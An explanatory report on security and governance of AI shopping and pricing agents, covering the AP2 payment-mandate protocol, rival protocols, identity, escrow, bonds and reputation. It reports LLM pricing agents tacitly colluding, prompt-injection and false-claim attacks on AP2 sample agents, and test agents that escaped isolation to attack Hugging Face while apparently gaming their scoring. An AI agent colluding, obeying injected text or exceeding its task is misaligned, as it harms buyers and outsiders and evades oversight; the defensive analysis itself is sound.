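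The evidence on language models comes from simulations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents repeatedly set prices, with instructions to maximise long-term profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't suggest collusion. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. A revised version from August 2026 reports that the result also holds for GPT-5.2.

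In Fish and colleagues' simulation, agents charged more when their instructions repeated the goal of long-term profit than when they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The agents that charged more also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers returned the simulation to an earlier point and inserted notes about avoiding a price war. Prices then rose substantially. A supplier could therefore push up prices by giving its agent an instruction that a regulator might consider harmless.

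Lee tested whether prices fall when competitors use different models. He tested each mix of models in 20 runs of 200 rounds each, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with reasoning set to the minimum. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. Sellers using Gemini captured 72%, and those using DeepSeek captured 24%. Sellers using GPT captured none because they raised prices above the monopoly level and drove too many buyers away.

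Mixing models didn't by itself reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. But Gemini earned less in mixed markets than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it and took more of the sales. Penalizing whichever seller raised the price first could therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

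These simulated markets have a fixed set of sellers, so high profits can't attract new competitors. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, but adoption alone doesn't show that prices rose. Private negotiation also helps buyers in the chair market, because a discount agreed between two agents is harder for other suppliers to detect and match. In the petrol market, German stations must disclose their prices, so software can detect every cut. Still, if the firm receives quotes of about $160 from four separate companies, it can't assume that the price is competitive.

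### When every buyer chooses the same supplier

Buyers who use copies of one agent can all fall for the same trick, but they can also cause trouble when nobody cheats. Suppose 1,000 offices need chairs this week, and each has a one-in-five chance of choosing a particular supplier. If they choose independently, the supplier will receive about 200 orders, and almost certainly between 160 and 240. If they all use copies of one agent that reads the same ratings and makes the same choice, the supplier will receive either 1,000 orders or none. It can't plan its stock for both, so its regular customers may find the chairs sold out while other suppliers have idle staff.

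The first agents' purchases can also influence what later agents buy if the marketplace promotes whatever has sold well. Reid and colleagues describe this as a way for errors to spread among agents that have no direct relationship. For example, a false report that one supplier's product was recalled for safety reasons could send buyers to a second supplier, and the marketplace would then promote the second supplier to even more buyers.

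The evidence for mass switching is weaker than the evidence on pricing. Reid and colleagues explain the mechanism but offer no measurements from a real market. Allouah and colleagues found that copies of one model share strong preferences, but in their experiments one agent's purchase didn't affect what the next one saw. Some randomness in the agents' choices would also keep the outcome from reaching 1,000 orders or none. If the swings did become large, the marketplace would have to limit them, perhaps with circuit breakers like those that pause trading on stock exchanges.

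### Systems whose owners never dealt with the agent

In 2026, agents reached computer systems whose owners had no dealings with them. These incidents show what can happen to outsiders when an agent goes beyond its task. However, the agents were taking part in tests or working on other tasks, not buying or selling, so the incidents are not evidence of how often a shopping agent would do the same.

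In the best documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, yet they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

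Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, which operated the agents, concluded only on 20 July that they had probably been responsible. Hugging Face therefore evidently found the attack before OpenAI did, and could not have learned the source from OpenAI until at least a week after the attack ended.

The Australian government waited much longer to learn that OpenAI's agents had accessed the country's Medicare portal in June. OpenAI became aware of the access in August, but the government, which depended on OpenAI for the news, did not hear of it until 10 September. That was at least ten weeks after the access and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out.

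The UK AI Security Institute has also tested agents with access to the live internet. Such tests can involve real websites whose owners never agreed to take part. The tester has the agent's logs, but a website's owner may see only a series of unexplained requests.

Commercial agents would leave outsiders with the same problem. Suppose the chair firm's agent can't find a delivery date, so it tries order numbers on the carrier's tracking page until one works and reads another customer's address. The firm's log might record only that the agent looked up a delivery. The visit would look ordinary to the carrier, and the other customer wouldn't know about it. A purchasing agent normally has fewer tools than an agent in a hacking test, which makes a serious break-in less likely. But a small firm has no security team to review its agent's logs, so it could take longer than OpenAI to notice. Incident-sharing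 schemes could help outsiders find out sooner, but only once somebody has noticed the incident.

### Who has a reason to prevent these losses?

An owner that buys a safeguard pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Economists call the losses that fall on others an externality. Suppose the chair firm could spend $300 a year to eliminate a 1% annual chance of an incident that would cost it $5,000 and outsiders $95,000. The safeguard would save the firm an average of $50 a year, so the firm has no financial reason to buy it, even though it would save the firm and outsiders together an average of $1,000 a year.

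Making the firm compensate outsiders would help only if they could trace the incident to its agent. If they could do so one time in four, the firm's expected saving would rise to $287.50, still slightly less than the cost of the safeguard. The firm would also have a reason not to report an incident, since reporting it would make a claim more likely. Waits like the Australian government's could therefore become common when an agent's owner faces less public scrutiny than OpenAI.

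Owners have better reasons to stop instructions that spread, because their own agents may be among the victims. A warning in an agent's own instructions also takes almost no effort to add. In the earlier example, each carrier produced an average of 1.2 new carriers. If one agent in five had a warning that made it fully immune, the average would fall to 0.96 and the spread would die out. But an owner would get most of that protection without adding the warning to its own agent, and if enough owners left it to others, the average would stay above one and the spread would continue.

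When an agent keeps prices high, its owner gains from the harm and has no reason to stop it. A supplier whose pricing agent earns more by matching competitors' prices would lose money by correcting it. Better logs and more careful testing wouldn't change this, since the agent is doing what its owner asked.

Reputation gives some owners a stronger incentive to add safeguards. A company that sells agents to 10,000 firms could lose many sales after a publicised incident, and it could add the $300 safeguard once for all of them, probably at a much lower cost per customer. Reputation works best as an incentive when outsiders can tell whose agent harmed them. But the vendor also competes for customers like the chair firm, which would gain only $50 a year from the safeguard and may choose a cheaper agent without it.

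## What do signed mandates and agent identities prove?

The chair firm can cap its agent's spending in its own software, but the supplier and the bank can't see that cap. If the agent claims to have permission to spend $6,000, they need a way to check the claim without trusting the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides signed records for this. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which lets an agent complete a purchase while its owner is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Two FIDO working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, are now developing the standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

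AP2 is still more of a design than a working system. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted reference implementation. Later that year, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues built their own test system for *Beyond the Mandate* because they could find no complete public deployment to study.

### From a $6,000 limit to a card charge

AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the supplier. A payment mandate covers what it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Both start as open mandates, which set limits before anyone knows the final order. Once there is an order, the agent signs closed mandates for it (*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*).

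The firm's agent first drafts the open mandates. These might allow it to buy 40 chairs under any of three item codes, from either of two suppliers, for no more than $6,000. A separate approval screen, which must not use a language model, shows the draft to the firm's office manager. She approves it with her fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs it, so nobody can raise the limit afterwards without invalidating the signature.

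The manager may sign with the key of a credential that an outside issuer gave her. Or the agent's vendor may sign with its own key after she approves the draft in the vendor's app. In that case, the supplier and the payment companies have to trust that the vendor showed her the draft accurately.

AP2 defines the spending limit in whole cents, so $6,000 is written as 600000, but one example in its documentation uses 100.50. If a payment company's software mistook the cents for dollars, it would let the agent spend $600,000 instead of $6,000.

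Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, and the agent must sign every order with the matching private key. A thief who copies the mandate from a log or mailbox can't spend with it without also stealing the private key.

The open payment mandate also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so no one can use the firm's permission to pay for chairs in a different shopping task, such as buying laptops.

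The two agents then negotiate, a step AP2 doesn't cover, and settle on $142 a chair plus $240 for delivery. The supplier signs a checkout that lists the items and the total of $5,920. From then on the firm's agent can't alter the price unnoticed, and the supplier can't plausibly deny having offered it.

The firm's agent puts a hash of that signed checkout into both closed mandates and signs them. If an attacker attaches the payment approval to an order for televisions, the hashes don't match and the payment fails. The same check detects any change a supplier makes to the item code after the agent has accepted. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of its open mandate, so nobody can pair the chair order with a more permissive mandate that the firm signed for something else.

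The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as the firm's digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures, compares the payee and the amount with the limits, and only then releases a payment token for this transaction. Someone who steals the token can't use it to pay for another order. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier, which compares the order with its latest checkout and with the limits on items. The supplier's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order before it takes the money. The supplier and the processor then return signed receipts.

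The supplier receives the checkout mandate but not the payment mandate, so it won't necessarily learn that the firm would have paid $6,000. But AP2 allows one company to fill several roles, so a supplier that processes its own payments could see the limit once the order is final and remember it for the next negotiation.

### Every agent counts as a possible attacker

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". AP2 therefore treats every language model and every agent as a possible attacker, including the firm's own, so the approval screen can't use a language model. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires companies to run every check in ordinary code, even if they use a language model to talk to customers. If hidden text makes the firm's agent act as if its limit is $9,000, the credential provider still compares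 the order with the actual $6,000 limit and refuses to pay.

Enforcing a mandate's limits has a big advantage over trying to build an agent that nobody can fool, because the credential provider doesn't need to know whether the agent is honest. AP2 claims that the limits keep the worst-case financial and logical effects of a manipulated agent "strictly bounded". This is true of the amount spent if the open mandate states the right limit and the payment companies enforce it.

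The limits on items are weaker because AP2 has the supplier check them. The payment companies normally receive only a hash of the order, so they can't tell whether it is for 40 chairs or four. A dishonest supplier can ignore the firm's item codes and still collect the money, though the mismatch stays in the signed records and would help the firm in a dispute.

A supplier can also reply that it doesn't support mandates, and AP2 then allows the agent to use an ordinary checkout instead. The firm has to decide beforehand whether its agent may do this. Otherwise a dishonest supplier can avoid all of AP2's checks by saying it doesn't support mandates.

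### Valid signatures on worthless chairs

Suppose the firm hasn't chosen a chair yet, so its open mandates set the $6,000 limit but name no item codes or suppliers. A dishonest supplier uses its catalogue to persuade the agent that its chairs are the best available, although the frames are cracked. The supplier signs a checkout for 40 chairs at $147.50 each with free delivery, or $5,900 in all, and the agent signs the closed mandates. The credential provider confirms that the amount is under the limit and releases the token. All the signatures are valid and the hashes match, but the firm has paid for worthless chairs.

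The mandate did cap the loss at $6,000, but the earlier calculation already used that figure as the maximum loss. The mandate therefore doesn't make it any safer to buy from strangers, and the firm should still buy only if the chance of a dishonest supplier is below about 9%.

Naming two suppliers that the firm already trusts would help more, because the credential provider would then refuse to pay anyone else. This is less effective if the firm names a marketplace. As Aviv and colleagues point out, many smaller sellers can trade under one marketplace identity, and the signed records may never identify the one that supplied the chairs.

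Item codes help if the firm knows exactly which chair it wants, but nothing in the protocol ties the code to what the supplier ships. AP2's built-in limits cover things such as merchants, items, quantities, amounts and payment dates, but not quality or delivery. Companies can define new limits, but a verifier that doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed, which may send the order back to a person. A new limit for "adjustable armrests" would still rely on the supplier's own description of its chairs.

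The records are more useful after the chairs arrive. If the signed checkout describes adjustable armrests and the boxes contain fixed ones, the firm can show a promise that the supplier can't deny making. But if the promise appeared only in the chat, AP2's records won't include it. AP2 doesn't prescribe what a checkout contains, so the firm could set its own software to sign only when the checkout includes every promise the firm cares about.

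### What attackers got past AP2's checks

According to *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of AP2's first version, the protocol gives strong guarantees about what an agent executes but doesn't constrain how the agent decides. The test manipulated product rankings and made an agent disclose another user's data. It was small, with ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger study of the sample agents that AP2's developers publish. They tried three attacks by placing text in product descriptions. One told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods, and it worked 90% of the time. Another tried to make the agent assemble an order that differed from what the customer had seen, and it worked 56% of the time. Both attacks used instructions, which better-trained models can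 learn to refuse.

The remaining attack added a claim about stock or about how one product related to another, without giving the agent any instructions. It made the agent switch from the cheaper item to a more expensive one 73.3% of the time. For example, a supplier might write that its $147.50 chair has replaced its $119 chair. An agent that believes this spends $1,140 more on 40 chairs and stays under the $6,000 limit. The order matches the listing, so it passes AP2's checks.

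These rates come from sample code running on Google's small Flash-Lite models, so a company's finished product might do better. But the false claims also succeeded against all 17 Google models in the study and against Google's consumer assistant. They succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one model from another vendor, which suggests that training can help. Louck and colleagues found that neither a model's vendor nor its price reliably indicated whether it would resist the claims.

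They also found two gaps in how AP2 applies its limits. First, the sample agent for purchases that a person approves on screen sets no limits in its mandates, and AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as passed, so the customer has to notice anything wrong. Second, the lookup of payment methods happens before any mandate exists, so no limit in a mandate can stop an agent from asking for someone else's payment methods. The lookup returns labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242" rather than full card numbers, but this information is still private.

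Louck and colleagues propose a defence that ties each lookup to the customer's session and each line of an order to the listing on display. In their tests it blocked the two instruction attacks without stopping any legitimate purchase. It can't block the false claim, so it asks the customer to confirm spending she hasn't authorised. But if the firm has already authorised $6,000, a switch from a $4,760 order to a $5,900 one probably wouldn't prompt that request.

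An attacker may also be able to raise the limit before the owner signs it. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this with a customer who wanted a camera for no more than $50. The shopping agent included a helper meant to flag any draft mandate that exceeded the customer's request, but a software update had loosened its instructions. The merchant then claimed in its catalogue that a $50 purchase might need up to $80 of "headroom", and its quoting tool returned a range of $50 to $80 with no named payee. The agent copied both into the draft. The customer saw the $80 limit and the merchant's explanation on the approval screen and signed. The merchant charged $80, and every signature was valid.

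The attack needs the weakened helper, a merchant that controls the quoting tool and a customer who accepts the explanation, so it isn't evidence that such overcharging is common. For the chair firm, the same percentage increase would turn $6,000 into $9,600. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, warn if there is no payee restriction and reject any amount above the customer's stated limit, all of which ordinary code can do.

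### Three orders under one mandate

A hijacked agent could also use one open mandate several times. Suppose it signs a $5,900 order with each of three suppliers within a minute. Each supplier sees one valid order, and each payment is below $6,000, but the total is $17,700.

AP2 forbids an agent that has signed one order from signing another under the same open mandate unless it receives a receipt showing that the first one failed. But AP2 assigns this duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which is the language model that the rest of the design treats as a possible attacker. Another part of AP2's documentation suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it. That is much safer, because hidden text that influences the model can't make the signing code approve a second order.

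If an attacker also controls the signing code, only the payment companies can stop the extra orders. AP2 says they "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, which in a technical standard makes the check optional. The firm can set a total budget for a reusable mandate. The payment companies then have to add up earlier payments, so after the first $5,900 only $100 remains. This works if one company sees every payment. If the mandate allows cards from two credential providers that don't share their totals, each might approve the full $6,000.

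Aviv and colleagues rate such reuse as a medium risk, at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 when several of the owner's agents can use one mandate at the same time. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes tying each mandate in AP2's first version to its context with a single-use number. According to Louck and colleagues, this adds about 3.8 milliseconds. The number would stop a copied mandate from working twice, but it wouldn't detect that the chairs are worthless.

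### What the other protocols check

AP2 is one of several schemes, and they verify different things. OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It connects an agent to a merchant's checkout software, and the payment provider issues a token that works only for one merchant, up to a set amount and until a set time. The merchant can be confident of the payment, but as first published the protocol didn't give it a mandate signed by the buyer. (Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, which shares the initials ACP, is a separate scheme for blockchain payments.)

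Web Bot Auth identifies a bot's operator. The operator publishes its public keys and signs its bots' requests, so a shop's website can tell a real request from an impostor's. The signature doesn't show which customer sent the bot or what that customer allowed it to buy.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same signing method for agents that Visa has approved. The agent signs each request for one merchant's site, and the signature includes a time limit and a number that works only once, so an attacker can't copy it to another shop or use it again later. The request can also carry details that help the merchant recognise the customer. Visa approves only the agent, so the merchant still can't tell whether hidden text has influenced an order.

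Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is the scheme most similar to AP2. Mastercard developed it with Google and has also contributed it to FIDO, according to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer. Louck and colleagues describe it as providing proof, after the purchase, of what the customer authorised. It can help settle a dispute over a payment but doesn't prevent the payment.

Researchers have published more attacks on AP2 than on the other protocols, but this doesn't show that AP2 is the least secure. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that earlier security studies concentrated on AP2 and x402, a protocol for paying through web requests, so the others have had less scrutiny.

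### An agent's identity, from issue to revocation

The supplier may want to know whose agent it is dealing with well before there is an order to sign. If an unknown agent asks it to hold 40 chairs until Friday, a payment mandate won't help, because nobody is paying yet. AP2 leaves identifying agents to the shopping protocols it works with.

To give an agent an identity, an issuer such as a bank, a business registry or the agent's vendor first checks that the firm exists and that the person applying may act for it. The issuer then signs a credential that links the firm's name to the agent's public key. When the agent contacts the supplier, the supplier sends it a random number to sign. A valid signature shows that the agent holds the private key now, and an eavesdropper can't reuse it because the next number will differ. The supplier also checks the issuer's signature on the credential and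 the credential's expiry date.

This identifies the owner but doesn't show what the agent may do. In authenticated delegation, the owner adds a signed statement of the agent's powers, for example that it may request quotes and reserve up to 40 chairs for 24 hours. The supplier can then refuse a reservation for 400 chairs. The signed limit gives the supplier some protection against unpaid reservations, which spending caps did not provide.

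The firm must be able to cancel the identity if someone steals the key or the firm stops using the agent. The issuer can publish a list of revoked credentials, but if suppliers download the list once a day, a thief can keep using the key for up to a day after the credential is listed. The issuer could instead issue one-hour credentials and stop renewing them after a theft, which cuts the delay to an hour. But the agent then needs 24 new credentials a day and can't identify itself when the issuer's servers are down.

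Mandates raise the same problem because AP2 doesn't specify how a supplier or a credential provider would learn that an owner has cancelled one, though it advises developers to let owners manage their active mandates. A short expiry therefore matters more than the ability to cancel. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish, and the sample open mandates in its documentation expire after an hour. A short expiry would also help a firm that changes its limit during a long negotiation, because the agent would need a new signature once the mandate expired.

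A valid signature shows only that someone used the signing key. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to establish who was operating the agent and what program it was running. In the paper's example, a buyer's agent purchases a laptop from a merchant's agent. The buyer first stores her biometric data with her agent, which checks her against it before accepting her commands. She then registers herself and the agent on a blockchain, where other agents can look up the link between them. The registration includes a code calculated from the agent's program.

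The buyer's agent gives the merchant's agent a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The proof covers both the biometric check and the program, so an impostor can't substitute different code. A separate credential states what the buyer allows the agent to do. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that verifying a proof takes milliseconds.

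The design fits a person better than a company, because if the chair firm's office manager leaves, the firm has to register the agent again under someone else. The proof also covers only the registered program. If that program sends its questions to a language model on a vendor's server, the proof doesn't show the supplier which model answered. Even a perfect link between the agent, its program and its owner doesn't prevent the agent from acting on a false catalogue.

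### Agents that nobody vouches for

Someone who runs an open-source agent on a home computer can create a key in seconds, or 1,000 keys to pose as 1,000 buyers, without any bank or vendor checking who owns them. A supplier that accepts all such agents exposes itself to fake reservations, but rejecting every agent without an issuer would turn away some honest customers and give issuers power over who may trade.

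AP2 offers a partial solution for payments. An owner who has a credential from a trusted issuer can use it to authorise any agent. The supplier can then take the order without knowing the agent's vendor, because it trusts the issuer to have obtained the owner's consent. For a request that comes before payment, such as holding stock, the supplier could ask for a small deposit.

The gap is harder to close when no issuer has given the seller's agent a credential. The firm can verify that one key signed both the quote and the checkout, but not whether a furniture company or a fraudster holds that key. A credential would give the firm a legal name to use in a complaint, but it wouldn't establish that the company is honest. Any record of the company's past conduct has to come from elsewhere.

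### Which software is running?

Attestation is signed evidence of what software is running on a machine. Usually, a security chip in the machine holds a private key from its manufacturer. As the machine starts, the chip records a hash of each piece of software that loads. A firm that wants to check the machine sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The firm then checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hashes with those of a version that it or an auditor has examined.

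Attestation would partly solve the firm's problem of confirming that the supplier's agent is the one it tested. It could also show a counterparty that an agent uses a model known to resist false claims. Louck and colleagues note that buyers currently can't verify this. Aviv and colleagues list missing attestation among AP2's weaknesses, including program versions that nobody can check and language models that an operator could swap unnoticed.

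The evidence covers only what the chip measured. If the supplier keeps its agent's instructions in a separate file outside the measurement, it can add "send the cheaper model when stock runs low" and the hashes will stay the same. The camera attack began with this kind of change to the instructions alone. Measuring the instructions would catch the change only if the firm knew which instructions to expect, and the supplier has good reasons to keep its bargaining strategy secret.

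Even complete measurement wouldn't reveal the owner's intentions. A supplier can run a sales agent that reports stock accurately from the database, with public instructions, and still enter 40 chairs in that database when it has none. Attestation can confirm that the right program read the entry, but not that the chairs exist or will be delivered.

The firm also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to extract the key. The zero-knowledge proofs in Binding Agent ID don't rely on a chip, but they also don't cover intentions, data or delivery.

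### What each instrument proves

| Instrument | What it proves | To whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 open mandate | The owner, or a vendor acting for the owner, approved these limits for this agent's key | Supplier and payment companies | Whether the limits match what the owner wanted |
| Supplier's signed checkout | The supplier offered these items at this price | The buyer's agent, and anyone who settles a dispute | Whether the description is true and the goods will arrive |
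| AP2 closed mandate | The agent's key approved this exact order under that open mandate | Supplier and payment companies | Why the agent chose it, and whether it signed other orders too |
| AP2 receipts | The supplier and the processor accepted or rejected the order | The buyer's agent and the payment companies | Delivery and quality |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | The payment provider allows a payment to this merchant up to a set amount | Merchant | What the buyer asked the agent to buy |
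| Web Bot Auth signature | Which operator's key signed the request | Website | Who the customer is and what she allowed |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol signature | An agent that Visa approved signed this request for this merchant | Merchant | Whether someone manipulated the agent's decision |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | What the customer authorised | Parties to a dispute | Whether the purchase was sensible, and whether the goods match it |
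| Agent identity credential | An issuer linked this key to this owner | Anyone who trusts the issuer | Whether the owner is honest, and whether someone has stolen the key |
| Binding Agent ID proof | The registered person activated the registered program | Other agents | That person's intentions, and any model outside the program |
| Attestation | Which software loaded on a machine | Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer | Unmeasured instructions, false data, the owner's intentions and delivery |

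## Which controls have to be shared between the parties?

An identity credential lets the chair firm check whose agent it is dealing with, but it doesn't ensure that the chairs arrive or that the firm gets its money back if they don't. That requires the supplier's cooperation or an intermediary between the two companies. Reid and colleagues therefore ask who can operate each control. The firm can cap its own spending without help, but it can't impose a cooling-off period on the supplier, read the supplier's logs or warn every other buyer about a fraud.

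Companies can share controls by signing an agreement, for example to test their agents before joining a marketplace or to accept a named arbitrator. They can also build rules into the systems their agents use, for example by making the messaging software reject any order without a delivery date. The companies may set these controls together, or a marketplace operator may set them for everyone who joins.

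In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare such systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in ways that driver training can't. They also point out that some of these systems work only when many people adopt them. If buyers and suppliers are matched at random, and one in ten of each uses the same confirmation system, both sides will have it in only one deal in 100.

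### Confirming the terms

An agreed vocabulary deals with misunderstandings such as the one over "delivery by Friday". The members of a purchasing platform might define delivery as the moment the goods reach the buyer's address. The platform's software would reject any order without a date or address, but it couldn't detect a wrong date or a supplier that doesn't intend to deliver.

Reid and colleagues also propose that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before either commits. If the firm's agent has misread the remark about the delivery charge, the two totals will differ and the platform can stop the order. Agents rarely check claims unless a procedure requires it, so the platform should make this step compulsory. The check fails when both agents state the same wrong terms, as they will if a hidden instruction has steered the firm's agent to the premium model.

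A cooling-off period gives the owner time to notice such a mistake. The manager who lowered the limit for server hardware too late, for instance, could still have cancelled the order. But buyers can misuse the right to cancel. Their agents could order from five suppliers at once and cancel four of the orders the next day. Each supplier would then set aside 40 chairs five times, on average, for every sale. A cancellation fee of 1%, or about $59, would discourage this while still letting the firm cancel a mistaken order cheaply.

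The cooling-off period has to come before any money moves. In *NIST RFI Response*, a submission to the US standards institute from the advocacy organisation Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) points out that nobody can recall a payment once it has settled or a message once it has been sent.

If the companies still disagree, they need rules that name an arbitrator and specify what counts as evidence. Otherwise each can sincerely insist that its agent acted correctly. Arbitrators are people, so arbitration is slow and can cost too much for small purchases. A $200 fee may be reasonable for a $5,920 order, but not for each of a thousand $5 purchases.

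### Escrow and the 29% threshold

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until agreed conditions are met. Suppose the supplier receives $1,500 of the firm's $6,000 when it accepts the order, and an escrow service holds the other $4,500 until the firm's staff have opened the boxes. A dishonest supplier can then take only $1,500. If p is the chance that the supplier is dishonest, and an honest deal still leaves the firm $600 better off, the firm's expected gain is 600(1 − p) − 1,500p. This is positive when p is below 600/2,100, or about 29%. Without escrow, p would have to be below about 9%.

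The improvement depends on how well the service judges the evidence. If it wrongly releases the $4,500 to one dishonest supplier in three, the firm's average loss to a dishonest supplier rises to $3,000 and the threshold falls to 600/3,600, or about 17%. Honest suppliers also face a risk, because a buyer could keep good chairs and claim they arrived broken. The service therefore needs evidence from someone other than the two companies. A carrier's delivery scan helps, though it shows only that the boxes arrived.

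Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol leaves the decision to another AI agent, called the evaluator. The buyer's and seller's agents sign the terms, and the payment and the finished work go into escrow. The evaluator then judges whether the work meets the terms, and the software pays the seller or refunds the buyer. In March 2026 a group of developers proposed ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard that builds on this arrangement. They cited more than $3 million in payments between agents on Virtuals' platform made with no escrow or check on the work, though Mao and colleagues caution that nobody has audited the figure. An evaluator can read a report or run a program, but to judge chairs it would have to rely on photographs or on a person who has seen them.

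The evaluator may also be dishonest. Mao and colleagues describe how a seller could bribe an evaluator, secretly run one, or register so many that the system would probably choose one of them. They suggest choosing evaluators at random, having several vote, and requiring each to deposit money that it would lose for misconduct.

Voting helps only if most evaluators are honest. If a cheat controls 30% of a large pool of evaluators, it wins 30% of decisions made by one randomly chosen evaluator, 22% of those made by three and 13% of those made by seven. If it controls 60%, it wins 60%, 65% and 71% respectively. When new evaluators are cheap to register, a cheat can gain a majority of the pool, and a bigger committee then makes the problem worse.

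### How large must a bond be?

A bond is money that the supplier deposits with a third party, here the marketplace, and forfeits if it is caught cheating. Suppose the supplier gains $5,000 by cheating and the marketplace catches it half the time. With a bond of B dollars, cheating brings the supplier 5,000 − 0.5B on average, so the bond must exceed $10,000 for cheating to lose money on average. If the marketplace caught only one cheat in ten, the bond would have to exceed $50,000.

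These figures assume the supplier keeps the $5,000 even when the marketplace catches it. If the marketplace can also take that money back, the supplier's average gain is 2,500 − 0.5B, and any bond above $5,000 is enough. Escrow makes recovery easier, so a marketplace that uses it can ask for smaller bonds.

A single bond may not be enough for a supplier with many open orders. The supplier could cheat ten buyers at once, gain $50,000 and forfeit only $10,000. The marketplace therefore has to increase the bond as the total value of the supplier's open orders rises, or limit how many open orders a supplier may have.

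Honest suppliers also pay for this protection. If a supplier could otherwise earn 8% a year on its money, a $10,000 bond costs it $800 a year. That is $1.60 an order for a supplier with 500 orders a year, but $80 for one with ten. If the marketplace also wrongly takes the bond on one honest order in 200, that adds an average of $50 an order. Large suppliers can bear these costs more easily, so high bonds may leave buyers with fewer suppliers.

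### Why cheap identities defeat reputation

A reputation system records each agent's past conduct and shows it to later counterparties. A marketplace can run the system, but needs buyers and sellers to report honestly. A bad record, like any punishment tied to a name, does little to deter a supplier that can easily take a new name.

The Sybil attack, which Douceur described in 2002, also lets a supplier fake a good record. Suppose it registers 50 buyer accounts, and each one "buys" a $100 chair and leaves a perfect review. The payments return to the supplier, so it pays only the marketplace's commission, which at 2% is $100 for all 50 sales. The supplier then cheats one real buyer out of $5,000 and abandons the name. Expelling it achieves little, because it can buy another record for $100.

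The marketplace could limit new suppliers to orders of $500, which would make each fraud less profitable but would prevent an honest new supplier from selling the firm 40 chairs. Software can look for accounts that share a payment card, an address or a pattern of activity, though a careful cheat will vary all three.

A reputation record can be misleading even when the reports in it are honest. Reid and colleagues cite research in which language models that combined agents' reports gave too much weight to praise relative to criticism. They recommend rewarding agents for reporting bad experiences. In August 2026 they found no reputation system in use that both resisted Sybil attacks and corrected this bias.

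### What verified owners would cost

A marketplace that knew who owned each account could count owners instead of accounts. On Moltbook, the number of owners would have been only a small fraction of the number of apparent participants. Counting owners requires what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, which means checking an owner's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions.

An agent could carry an identifier that works like a licence plate, which lets the authorities find a car's owner without displaying the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the names of agents' owners and release them only for legal action. The supplier would learn only that a real person or company was responsible for the agent.

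The intermediary's list would still be a tempting target for thieves. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, suppliers could also share records of what its owner had bought and at what price. A separate identifier for each marketplace would prevent this. But then a supplier expelled from one marketplace could join another with no record of the expulsion, unless the intermediary told both marketplaces that the two identifiers belonged to the same owner.

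Some honest owners would fail the checks because they lack the right documents, a bank account or a registered business. In a marketplace with 100,000 honest owners, a 2% failure rate would shut out 2,000 of them. A marketplace could reduce this harm by letting agents with unverified owners make small prepaid purchases and requiring verified owners only for agents that write reviews, handle large orders or act as evaluators.

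Imperfect verification can still be useful. One proposal, proof of personhood, would give each person at most one root credential, from which all their agents' credentials derive. People could still register several companies or rent their credentials to a cheat. But if each rented credential cost $100, the 50 false buyers in the earlier example would cost $5,000, which would cancel the gain from the fraud.

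### Why does nobody issue these identities?

Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards for such credentials mature. But there is no issuer that most companies trust. A vendor can vouch for its own customers' agents but has no commercial reason to vouch for a competitor's agents or for one on somebody's home computer. Because few agents carry credentials, suppliers don't ask for them, and so owners won't pay for them. Vendors' identity systems also may not work together, and no institution has clear responsibility for connecting them.

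Reid and colleagues compare the gap with the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically, which helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Let's Encrypt had an easier task because software can check whether an applicant controls a web address, whereas an issuer of agent identities must also find out who owns the agent. That costs money for every applicant and exposes the issuer to complaints when it makes a mistake. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be able to do it, but none had taken it on by August 2026.

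### Logs that neither company can rewrite

When the wrong chairs arrive, the firm and the supplier each have a log that the other can't inspect. Reid and colleagues propose joining such logs through a shared identity system and having each company sign its own part.

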